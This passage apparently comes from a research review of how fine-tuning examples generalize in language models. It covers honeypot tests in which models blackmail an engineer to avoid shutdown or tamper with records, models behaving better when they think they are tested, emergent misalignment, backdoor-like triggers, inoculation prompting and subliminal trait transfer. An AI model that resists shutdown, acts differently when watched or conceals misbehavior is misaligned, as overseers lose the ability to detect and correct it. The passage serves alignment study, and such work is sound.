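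Coverage by situation is even harder to check, since the model can judge its situation only from its input. If it behaves well because the input looks like a test, its good behavior in tests doesn't cover real situations. In Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a 2025 study of models placed in fictional workplace dilemmas, the model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. That is only a correlation, but Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) later intervened directly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, they report that suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being tested raised its blackmail rate in one scenario from 0 to about 7 percent.

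### Near-copies of the test against advice about dilemmas

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of training close to a test with training far from it. They were trying to fix the behavior that the 2025 study had found. In that study's best-known scenario, a model working as an email agent learns that the company will shut it down and that the engineer in charge is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the engineer in up to 96 percent of runs. Such a scenario is called a honeypot because it offers the model something it should not take.

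When Anthropic trained the Claude 4 models, nearly all of the safety data consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. To fill this gap, the team had Claude generate scenarios with the same structure as the test honeypots, and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not misbehave. By human standards, these transcripts come close to ideal coverage of the kind of case being tested. Yet training on them lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average rate of misaligned choices only from 22 to 15 percent across honeypots involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

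The team then changed the responses but kept the same sort of scenario. While generating the new responses, they gave the model extra instructions, which they removed before training. The best of these told it to think carefully about the role of AI, to object openly to unjust rules, and to leave final decisions to humans. The assistant refused the bait in both sets of transcripts, but in the new set it more often reasoned about its values as it did so. This reasoning appeared in the visible answer because the team had turned off the model's separate thinking text. The rate fell to about 3 percent. The pattern was similar when they cut each of the compared datasets to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference.

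The last dataset dropped the honeypots. Instead, a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how far automated defenses should be able to act without human approval. The assistant declines to name a number and suggests separating easily reversed actions from those that could cut off customers. It uses no tools and has nothing of its own at stake.

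| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals of similar honeypots | about 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals that also reason about values | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More refusals that reason about values | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | about 3 million | about 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on 28 times as much data resembling the test. It also produced the best result on a separate automated audit of a broader range of misbehavior, but Kutasov and colleagues report in their shorter account that training on prompts very like the test did not improve the audit result at all.

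The advice data was not completely independent of the test. The process that generated it began by giving a model a summary of the worrying behavior, a willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests, so the advice targeted the same fault in a different setting. Someone sorting the transcripts by type would still have grouped the near-copies, but not the advice, with the test, and would have predicted the results badly.

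### Falling back on the prior

Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that a model falls back on its pretraining prior where it has had little safety training, and they explain the original blackmail this way. On this account, Claude took the honeypot prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story would, and many AIs in science fiction behave worse than Anthropic would like.

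In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when it had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Part of the effect of its safety training therefore seems to have depended on the name, which the developers presumably didn't intend. The model still misbehaved quite often under the name Claude, so the name explains only some of the problem.

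They also tried to change the prior directly. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories in which an AI behaves well, none of them specifically about blackmail, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less than one that had skipped the stories. With a larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. (Midtraining on a written specification works in a similar way.)

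In another experiment, a scaled-down version of the usual safety training barely lowered the rate of the behavior in a smaller model and soon stopped helping. This fits the idea that ordinary safety training failed to remove the behavior, and counts against the training having created it.

The evidence supports the hypothesis but doesn't rule out other explanations. An unfamiliar name might make a scenario seem more fictional, and stories about good AIs are also examples of good conduct, although in a different format. The team admit they can't fully explain why several of their methods work. Still, more than one kind of evidence supports the hypothesis, and it makes a useful prediction: in cases the training doesn't cover, the model will do whatever the earlier text makes likely, which need not be random or cautious.

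One of the team's simplest changes was to the reinforcement learning on harmful chat requests. They left each user's message as it was, but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and used more varied system prompts, the standing instructions at the top of the input. The models then improved somewhat faster on the honeypots. Because the team made both changes together, we can't attribute the faster improvement to the tool descriptions alone. But the result makes sense if the mere presence of tools helps determine which kind of input the model treats a request as.

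### Whether the better examples were simply better data

A skeptic could accept all these numbers but attribute the improvement to data quality, since the plain refusals were mediocre and the later responses were better written. The ablations, in which the team removed one step of the process at a time, partly support this. In the last step of producing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19 percent, nearly as high as with no added data. Leaving out the rewriting of the users' questions raised the rate only to 2 percent, which was within the margin of error. So advice about dilemmas did little by itself, and nearly all of the benefit depended on how the assistant responded.

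But the rewriting could have changed the reasons, tone, thoroughness and judgment together, and the study doesn't separate their effects. Its title attributes the result to the reasons, which slightly overstates what the experiment shows.

*Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) comes closer to separating values from polish. Lowet and Kurzeja used nearly the same process to write two collections of advice and stories, each about 45 million tokens long, one based on Anthropic's constitution and the other on a handbook about careful work that had no values content. They trained small add-ons on each collection for open models of up to 8 billion parameters, then attacked the models with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past safety training. The constitution collection made the models more resistant, while the careful-work collection made them less resistant than they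 were with no add-on. If polish alone were responsible, both collections should have helped.

This result is limited because the models were small and the main tests concerned jailbreaks more than honeypots. The strongest version of the method also made models refuse 10 to 18 percentage points more harmless requests, so some of the gain may come from a general reluctance to answer. The two collections differed in subject as well as in values.

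Even if the better-data explanation is right, coverage by kind isn't enough. The plain refusals all came from the right kind of scenario and showed the right action. If they were still poor data, it was because the model carried over too little from them to the test, and neither the scenario's label nor the correctness of the action would have revealed that. Using better data is sound advice, but it requires finding out which data is better for this model.

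### Where more coverage is the right answer

Kutasov and colleagues consider it sensible to train directly on exactly the cases one cares about when the fault is narrow, such as weakness to one specific jailbreak. The developer then wants only to fix that fault, which takes little generalization. But they object to treating a symptom of a broader problem as if it were a narrow fault.

Coverage also works well when use resembles training. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment that varied the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning. With no Arena data, the model beat a reference model on 23.5 percent of test prompts from the same site, and with 70 percent Arena data, it won on 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5 to 65.9. For a company whose customers asked only Arena-style questions, the gain would far outweigh the loss.

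*Broadening the training set for alignment* argues, more ambitiously, that developers should widen the training set until few important cases lie far outside it. It gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. If the network trains on forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork falls in a small gap between familiar examples, but a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further out. The essay recommends varying relevant features, for example by adding decisions such as whether to copy the model's weights out of the company when a user argues that this would prevent a disaster. It also recommends varying irrelevant features, such as length and setting, so that the model learns to ignore them.

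The essay points out that a network always generalizes correctly by its own standards, so those standards matter however broad the training set is. Developers also have to guess which features are relevant before they can vary them.

The essay also describes how broadening can backfire. If most of a model's training rewards seeking power, and a final set of examples trains it to conclude that it is a helpful assistant that would never seek power, a model that reasons well may decide that the final examples were mistaken. More examples help most when they agree with the rest of the training.

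### Why training on the test weakens the test

A honeypot is useful mainly as a sample of a much larger set of situations that nobody has written down. Suppose a model with a general fix would pass a new honeypot 95 percent of the time, and a model with only a narrow patch would pass 20 percent of the time. A pass is then nearly five times as likely from the model with the general fix. If developers train on near-copies of the honeypot, both models may pass 95 percent of the time, and a pass would no longer be evidence for either.

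Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on synthetic honeypots, but in situations very different from those honeypots it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

A test can lose value even if none of its prompts enter the training data. A team that tries many datasets and keeps the one with the best honeypot score has fitted its choice to the honeypots. The advice dataset came out of this kind of iteration, so its result on the separate audit is stronger evidence than its 1 percent on the honeypots.

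### Auditing a claim of coverage

Suppose the developer of the office assistant claims that her data covers contact with outsiders. An auditor can check this in four steps.

The auditor asks for a written definition of the kind of case the claim covers. It should let two people sort new cases the same way, including awkward ones such as a contractor with a company email address. It should also state the expected behavior and whether the claim extends to other routes, such as chat channels and scripts. She should settle all this before seeing any results, because otherwise the developer can dismiss any failure as a different kind of case.

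The auditor keeps the decision the model faces the same and changes details that should not matter, such as the wording, the language, the AI's name, the available tools and any hint that the situation is a test. Murray and colleagues automated part of this search. Their program combines features of prompts, has a model write new prompts with those features, and returns more often to the features that produced the worst answers. They then wrote twenty rewordings of each prompt the search had found and sampled a hundred answers to every version, and most of the failures persisted.

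The variations should include cues from the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a set of ordinary questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a *fishing* trip, 8.7 percent of the answers were misaligned. In a related experiment, a model trained on 10,000 examples of good behavior after the bad ones still had a similar problem, and an auditor who used only the standard questions would have passed both models.

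The number of runs also matters. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, twenty runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above nearly 14 percent. Ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 runs without a failure.

The auditor varies what should matter by making the smallest change that reverses the right answer, such as replacing the journalist's address with a colleague's. Without pairs of cases that have opposite right answers, an assistant that asks permission for everything would get a perfect score. Murray and colleagues found Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing an ordinary programming request, apparently because it contained words like "invoice" and "voucher".

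People who have not seen the training data should write new test scenarios, and nobody should use the results to choose between training runs. Lynch and colleagues did something close to this after newer Claude models had stopped blackmailing anyone in the original test. In one of their scenarios, a startup founder asks an agent to tidy up company files that show a suspicious payment to himself. Claude Opus 4.6 tampered with the records in 8 of 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. The team searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so these figures don't estimate how often such failures happen in ordinary use. They do show that a perfect score on the blackmail test didn't rule out other harmful conduct by agents.

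Some cases cannot be safely tested directly because a failure might be catastrophic. *Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) considers inputs on which an AI really could escape human control if it tried. It proposes studying how behavior carries over between safer situations until researchers can justifiably predict behavior in the dangerous ones. A claim that such a case is covered therefore depends entirely on whether the model treats the safe and dangerous situations as alike.

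## Testing whether the same examples teach different models the same thing

Giving two models different priors and then training both on the same examples is the most direct test of whether a model's prior shapes what it learns from examples. If the examples alone determine what a model learns, the two models should end up alike. Li and colleagues ran this test using opinions about cheese.

### One set of cheese preferences, two values

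Li and colleagues call their method *model spec midtraining*. A model spec is a document in which a developer describes how a model should behave, and often why. The developer generates a large and varied set of documents that discuss the spec, trains the model on them as it did on web pages, and then fine-tunes it on demonstrations. The developer hopes that a model that has learned the reasons for a behavior will extend the demonstrations in the intended way. The team also used the method to reduce misbehavior by AI agents, but the cheese experiment shows the effect of the documents more clearly.

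1. The researchers wrote two specs around the same cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One spec explains the preferences by affordability, and the other explains them by pro-American values.
2. They generated documents from each spec and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1-8B on each set. This is an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, and they used the base version.
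3. They fine-tuned both copies on exactly the same chat transcripts, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences.
4. They tested both copies on subjects other than cheese.

The copy with the affordability documents consistently preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transportation and fashion. The copy with the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

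Three rules would explain choosing cream cheese over Brie: prefer what is affordable, prefer what is American, or prefer these particular cheeses and infer nothing else. No example in the transcripts distinguishes between these rules, so the documents determined which one the models learned.

Reading about a behavior can change how a model learns from demonstrations of it. Marks and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no demonstration of Pangolin doing so. On Marks and colleagues' account, statements about an assistant are evidence about its character, just as demonstrations are.

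Documents that praise American products might make a model pro-American even without the cheese transcripts. To check this, Li and colleagues trained more copies on the documents and general instructions, but not the transcripts. Averaged over four training runs, these copies extended the values to new areas less well than the copies trained on both the documents and the transcripts.

### Separating the effect of the documents from the effect of the examples

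The control shows that the cheese transcripts had an added effect, but that effect might have been the same for every model. Cream cheese is cheap, so the transcripts could slightly increase any model's preference for cheap things, regardless of which documents it was trained on first. Showing that the documents changed what the transcripts taught requires a fourth group of models, trained on neither.

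Baines and colleagues set out the comparison in their attempt to reproduce the experiment. Write *T*(*d*, *c*) for how strongly a model shows the value, where *d* is 1 if it read the documents and *c* is 1 if it trained on the cheese transcripts. The documents changed the lesson of the transcripts if

$$\big[T(1,1) - T(1,0)\big] - \big[T(0,1) - T(0,0)\big] > 0$$

The first bracket is the transcripts' effect on a model that has read the documents, and the second is their effect on a model that has not. Suppose the transcripts raise the preference for cheap things from 60 to 75 percent in the model that has read the documents, and from 50 to 52 percent in the one that has not. The difference is 15 − 2 = 13 points. If the transcripts had raised the first model's preference only from 60 to 62 percent, the difference would be zero, and the two models would have learned the same thing from them.

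Baines and colleagues made this comparison for both values in six open models. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. In Llama, the effect was 0.160 for the American value but slightly negative for affordability. In Mistral's Nemo model, it was 0.199 for affordability and almost zero for the American value. In three of the models, the pro-American documents produced stronger pro-American sentiment without the cheese transcripts than with them. Baines and colleagues conclude that the documents' general influence on the models is well supported, but that their influence on what the transcripts teach is small and inconsistent.

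That reading is fair, though six clear positives out of twelve are far more than chance would give. If there were no real effect, 95 percent intervals would produce an average of about 0.3 clearly positive results out of twelve. But each interval comes from a single training run, so it leaves out the variation between runs, and the team had to reconstruct some of the original data and scoring. The cheese experiment therefore shows that a prior can change what a model learns from a fixed set of examples, but not that a developer can rely on this happening in a given model.

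The same team got a much larger effect in an invented sea-trading world, which they designed to avoid associations from pretraining. In this world, a clerk assigns crews to trading runs. One set of documents describes clerks who follow an egalitarian charter, and another describes clerks who maximize profit. The team then fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion weights, on 8,192 assignments for which the charter and profit favored the same crew. On new assignments where the two conflicted, the model given the charter documents followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the model given the profit documents chose profit 92 percent of the time.

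The effect was easy to undo with a small number of conflicting examples. When the team replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with assignments that favored the opposing motive, charter-following in the first model fell to 13 percent, and profit-seeking in the second fell to 46 percent. One would expect something like this from Bayes' rule, since a prior decides between two motives only while the examples fit both equally well. More surprisingly, the charter models trained with and without the conflicting examples discussed and endorsed the charter at about the same rate in ordinary chat.

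The training method matters too. Using a different model, Baines and colleagues compared fine-tuning on demonstrations with reinforcement learning on the same sort of ambiguous assignment. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percent after fine-tuning on demonstrations, but by only 8 percent after reinforcement learning without written-out reasoning. After that reinforcement learning, all the models favored profit by a small majority.

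OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, also found that later training can erase such differences. The researchers used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well and a second on 230,000 about AIs that behave badly, while a third skipped this stage. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, the first two copies scored about the same, and on one benchmark the second did better. The three copies' average scores on tests of the models as agents did not differ significantly.

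This result counts against the idea that a prior, once installed, affects everything a model learns afterwards. It is a weaker objection to the cheese experiment, because the shared training contained no safety demonstrations. The math and coding problems gave the models few chances to choose between values, so this experiment mainly tested whether the documents' effect would last.

### The same insecure code, unrequested and requested

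Another way to test the thesis is to keep the model and its responses the same and change the user's request. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which the assistant wrote insecure code that the user hadn't requested, and gave no warning. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers now call this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehavior emergent misalignment, after the paper's title.

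The team also built two control datasets. One paired the original requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the team's tests. The second control shows that the insecure code alone was not enough, because its answers were identical to those in the dataset that did produce misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggested that the request matters because it gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write the code.

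Marks and colleagues' persona selection model generalizes this suggestion. Training on an example raises the weight of each character in proportion to how likely that character was to give that answer. This is Bayes' rule again, applied to characters instead of rules.

| Character | Weight before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Weight after one example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-meaning | 98% | 1% | 55% |
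| Malicious | 1% | 50% | 28% |
| Careless | 1% | 30% | 17% |

Each figure in the last column is the starting weight multiplied by the chance beside it, then divided by the sum of those products. The products are 0.98, 0.5 and 0.3 percent, which add up to 1.78 percent, and 0.98 is 55 percent of that. The malicious character started out very unlikely, but it was fifty times as likely as the well-meaning one to produce the training data.

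If the user requested insecure code and all three characters would comply equally often, the calculation multiplies every character's weight by the same number, so their relative weights don't change. The same code is evidence about which character wrote it only when the user didn't request it.

The starting weights matter as much as the request. If the malicious and careless characters had started at 0.01 percent each instead of 1 percent, the unrequested code would have left the well-meaning character at more than 99 percent. A developer could not tell from the example alone which of these two models she was training.

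The arithmetic illustrates the account but does not describe the training algorithm. A second example would cut the well-meaning character's share to under 3 percent, whereas misalignment emerged gradually in Betley and colleagues' experiments. Nobody has extracted a list of characters and percentages from a network. The careless character's share also rises with the malicious one's, so we can't use the account to predict how much of the change will be malicious.

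Some evidence suggests that the change is tied to a character. Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned base models on the insecure code. The misalignment rate was 58 percent when the chat format labeled the model's side of the conversation "Assistant", but under 6 percent when the label was "User_2". With secure code, the rate was below 3 percent under either label.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that is harder for this account to explain. Models fine-tuned on unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, became more misaligned, while models trained on popular tastes did not. Betley and colleagues had concluded that the data must "latently encode malicious intent", but few people would find malicious intent in a taste for bad recorder playing. One possible explanation, though only an after-the-fact one, is that such tastes are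 more common among characters who reject what others value. The result supports the broader claim that a person reading the examples may not see what the model learns from them.

### Asking for a trait in order not to teach it

Tan and colleagues developed *inoculation prompting*, a technique that works much like the control in which users asked for insecure code. Developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave it out when they use the model. In one experiment, the team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on arithmetic problems with answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model almost always answered new questions in English, but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to capitalize instead, the model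 answered in Spanish and hardly ever used capitals.

In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. A model trained on it answered in Spanish about 60 percent of the time and in French about 40 percent. Training with the Spanish instruction added to only the Spanish half produced a model that reliably answered in French.

The technique also worked on emergent misalignment. When "You are a malicious, evil assistant" preceded every example of insecure code, the finished model wrote insecure code but showed very little broad misalignment. The same sentence substantially reduced the misalignment from training on unusual tastes. A placebo instruction, which described a model that writes code but mentioned no flaw, gave no protection.

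In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on a small open model that they trained on openly evil answers. An automated judge scored the trained model's answers for evil from 0 to 100. The model scored about 92 without inoculation and about 32 with instructions that asked for evil, drawn from a set of three. A single fixed instruction brought the score close to zero, but it also kept the model from learning a harmless habit in the same data, writing in capitals.

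The formula for the effect of a single training step suggests why asking for a trait works. The size of the step depends on *G*, the gap between what the model currently predicts and the answer in the example. If an instruction already makes the answer likely, the gap is small and training has little to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) measures how much work the instruction does as

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question with the instruction})}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question without it})}$$

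where both probabilities are the model's own before this training. In the invented example, the chance of insecure code was 1.78 percent with no request. If a request raises it to 90 percent, the code becomes about fifty times as likely and *A* is about 3.9. The request then accounts for nearly all of the surprise, so training has no need to make the model more malicious.

Grant and colleagues found the pattern this predicts. The instructions reduced the model's prediction error on the evil answers and reduced the push toward the network's internal direction for evil almost to zero. The researchers caution that this is one effect among several, because inoculation still worked when they removed this component of the training signal altogether.

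### Explained away, or tied to the prompt

A less reassuring possibility is that the model learns the unwanted trait in full but ties it to the instruction. This would produce the same results, because tests without the instruction would miss the trait. The rule "Misbehave when the prompt looks like this, and behave well otherwise" fits every inoculated example and is a rival rule of the same kind as Goodman's grue.

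This does not seem to be the whole explanation, because distinctive but irrelevant prompts protected the model less than relevant ones in both Tan and colleagues' placebo test and Grant and colleagues' controls. Instructions made of random sentences left 97 percent of the evil score in place, and neutral instructions left 95 percent. Instructions that asked for a different fault, flattery, left 66 percent on average, though this varied greatly between instructions. Much of the protection therefore comes from the instruction's meaning. But Grant and colleagues also found that most of the evil remaining after inoculation disappeared when they tested the model under a different system prompt from the one used in training, so what the model had learned was partly tied to its context.

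Dubiński and colleagues looked for the hidden trait directly by training eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then testing them under other system prompts. Harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" brought out misaligned answers. They had no such effect on the original model or on a version trained on secure code.

They also revisited Betley and colleagues' control in which users asked for insecure code. GPT-4.1 models trained on that dataset still gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the questions came with a note about preparing class materials, which resembled the training requests, 7.1 percent of the answers were misaligned. The invented calculation, in which a request leaves every weight unchanged, is therefore too simple for this model. Some characters may comply with such a request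 more readily than others, or the model may have learned to misbehave when a prompt mentions teaching. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

Another of their tests shows how unpredictable the boundary can be between prompts that trigger a trained behavior and prompts that don't. It used a dataset in which 90 answers to personal questions matched Hitler's biography without naming him. Models trained on it without inoculation called themselves Hitler 31 percent of the time when a formatting cue from the data was present. Adding the inoculation instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this when the models were tested without a system prompt. When the instruction was also used in testing, the rate was close to 100 percent, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often triggered the behavior. With a differently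 worded inoculation instruction, only prompts very similar to it did so.

Tying behavior to a prompt can also hide what a developer wants the model to learn, because if every example carries the instruction, none shows the good behavior without it. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied training sets in which only 5 percent of the examples were free of the unwanted trait. They gave those clean examples a variety of ordinary prompts, repeated them until they made up a quarter of the training data, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and trait, this preserved more of the wanted behavior and produced less of the unwanted trait than inoculating every example.

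In one comparison, varying the prompts attached to the clean responses improved results even though the responses were identical and repeated equally often, so repetition alone didn't account for the gain. The clean responses with varied prompts work as discriminating examples because they contradict the rule that the good behavior belongs only with the instruction. They also depend on correct sorting, since putting flawed examples among the supposedly clean ones substantially increased the leakage.

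Inoculation might explain a trait away, so that the model never learns it, or it might tie the trait to a prompt. Either way, the same response teaches different things in different contexts, so the distinction matters little for the thesis about examples. It matters a lot to developers, though, because a trait the model never learned is safer than one a stray phrase can trigger, and standard tests may not distinguish them.

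### Holding the whole training file fixed

Betley and colleagues' requested and unrequested code are different training examples, even though the code is the same, because the requests differ. This comparison and the inoculation experiments show that context affects what a model learns from a response. Someone who trusts coverage can accept these results and reply that the developer should simply read the inputs as carefully as the outputs. To show the effect of the prior, an experiment has to keep the whole training file fixed, as the cheese experiment did.

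Tan and colleagues tested this for inoculation in a small experiment. They first taught a model that it speaks Spanish when the system prompt says "You are Bob" and writes in capitals when the prompt says "You are Alice". Then they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalized Spanish. With "You are Bob" attached to the examples, the model was much less likely to pick up a general habit of answering in Spanish, and the effect was about as strong as that of an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The prompt had no such effect on a model that had not first learned about Bob. "You are Alice" worked less well, and the team could not explain why.

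O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried the idea on a larger scale. They invented a quarantine mode with a name the model had never seen, and trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in this mode but behave normally outside it. They then fine-tuned the model on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with system prompts that put it in quarantine mode. A comparison model was fine-tuned on the same advice with the same prompts, but wasn't trained on the documents.

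Outside the mode, the comparison model gave risky advice 49 percent of the time, and the model with the documents 21 percent. On broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 41 and 17 percent. Harmless habits in the same data, such as answering in German, still carried over to ordinary use, so the documents hadn't simply stopped the model from learning.

The documents' meaning explains only part of this. Misalignment also fell, by an average of about 9 points for risky advice and 13 points on the broader tests, when the documents instead said that the mode made an AI relate everything to baking or the Golden Gate Bridge, or that it changed nothing. The main result did not hold in a smaller model from the same family, and it was mixed in a larger one. The risky behavior also wasn't confined to the named mode, since telling the model that it was in "sandbox mode", without using the invented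 name, raised its rate of risky advice from 21 to 38 percent. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better against risky advice and about as well on the broader tests.

In each of these experiments, the researchers created the prior by training on data. In the cheese experiment, one model was trained on documents about affordability and the other on documents about America, so their training data differed overall and it is no surprise that the models did too. But claims of coverage usually concern the fine-tuning examples, and an auditor who received only the cheese transcripts would have had identical files for two models with different values. To predict the difference, she would have needed the documents from the earlier stage or tests of the models themselves.

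Training several base models on the same files partly avoids the objection, although the models still differ in pretraining data and design. Baines and colleagues trained six models on the same documents and cheese transcripts, and the transcripts' added effect ranged from slightly negative to about 0.2. After training on the dataset of requested insecure code, GPT-4.1 had a misalignment rate of 7.1 percent on questions about class materials, but GPT-4o reached only 0.3 percent after training on the same file. Neither comparison identifies which difference between the models was responsible.

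Some of a model's inductive bias may be measurable before fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning on bad behavior. They could partly predict from those recordings how misaligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards.

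## Reading the data and what that can certify

The cheese transcripts were at least about taste, so a careful reader could have guessed several values a model might learn from them. But in *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from data that has no visible connection to the trait. This is a problem for anyone who prefers explicit data because people can read it.

### A fondness for owls from lists of numbers

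Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) studied distillation in *Subliminal Learning*. In distillation, developers train one model (the student) to imitate the outputs of another (the teacher). Their main experiment had five steps.

1. They instructed a model to love owls, which made it the teacher.
2. They asked the teacher to continue lists of numbers, and it answered with more numbers, such as 285, 574, 384.
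3. They discarded every answer that departed from a strict format, so that only lists of numbers remained.
4. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on these answers, without the instruction about owls. This copy was the student.
5. They asked the student many versions of the question "What's your favorite animal?"

Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press release for the version *Nature* published in April 2026, reports that students named the teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a student whose teacher had no favorite. The comparison student also trained on numbers, so training on numbers can't by itself explain the gap.

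Computer code and step-by-step math solutions carried traits too, and some of the traits were harmful. Students became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher's math reasoning, although the team had kept only correct solutions with nothing objectionable in them. Training on number lists had the same effect, even after the team removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* quotes Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, who thinks meaningful references to the traits may have stayed in the data after filtering. Cloud and colleagues looked for such references by reading many examples, asking AI classifiers to find them, and showing examples to a model in its prompt. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait. Cloud told the magazine that even the model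 that wrote the numbers couldn't match them to traits better than chance. Leftover references seem unlikely in bare numbers but are more plausible in the math reasoning, which has more room for hints.

Later experiments suggest that even when the training text is meaningful, its meaning may matter little. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) used faithful paraphrases written by a teacher with a favorite animal. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the paraphrased text was unrelated to dolphins, and by 18.1 points when the text contradicted the preference. In *Mechanist* (2026), a student trained on an unsafe teacher's answers about laboratory work became substantially less safe, even though a filter had kept only the safe answers.

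### Why the shared base model matters

A student based on Qwen2.5, a model from a different company, did not acquire the preference when trained on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano. Transfer also failed between most of the OpenAI models that Cloud and colleagues tried. It worked between GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, probably because OpenAI developed both from the same saved weights.

Training on the same file of numbers gave one model a preference for owls and left the other unchanged, so the file alone can't explain the difference. The signal lies in the combination of the data and a particular network. An auditor who finds no message about owls in the numbers hasn't overlooked anything, because they don't contain one. If they had, such as through a code in which 15 stood for the letter *o*, any capable learner could in principle have picked it up, and an auditor could reasonably search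 the file for it.

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from identical weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent toward matching the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the inputs.

The reasoning is easiest to follow when training minimizes squared error. Let *v* be the small change that made the teacher different from the shared starting point, and let *J(x)* record how much each output at *x* shifts when each weight shifts. The teacher's output at *x* then differs from the student's by about *J(x)v*. Gradient descent with step size η changes the student's weights by *u*, where

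$$u = \eta\, J(x)^\top J(x)\, v \qquad\text{and so}\qquad u \cdot v = \eta\, \lVert J(x)\,v \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square can't be negative, so the student's change never points away from the teacher's. The teacher's change *v* includes everything it learned, and the input *x* can be a list of numbers. If the two networks start from different weights, the gap between their outputs also reflects their different starting points, and the argument fails.

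The theorem covers only one very small training step, and it doesn't determine how much of any particular trait transfers. It also doesn't strictly apply to the owl experiment, because the teacher there got its preference for owls from an instruction while its weights stayed the same as the student's. Still, the theorem makes the result much less mysterious.

The effect also occurs in a small image classifier, without any language. Cloud and colleagues trained a teacher to recognize handwritten digits, then trained a student that started from the same initial weights. The student learned to classify handwritten digits, even though its training included no images of them and did not use the outputs that stand for digits.

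Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, used no teacher. They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on lists of randomly generated numbers between 0 and 999, then estimated whether training on each number would push the model toward or away from naming the elephant as its favorite animal. They trained a fresh copy without the 27 percent of numbers estimated to push hardest away from that answer. It answered "elephant" 80 percent of the time, up from 17 percent before training. Skipping a random 27 percent made almost no difference.

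All the information about elephants lay in which random numbers were skipped, and Long and Paulo chose those using the model. The numbers that worked best varied between models, even those built by the same recipe with a different random seed or data order. Their note is preliminary and concerns mostly harmless preferences, but it is the cleanest evidence so far that the effect of data can depend on something no reader could find in the data.

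### Transfer between different models

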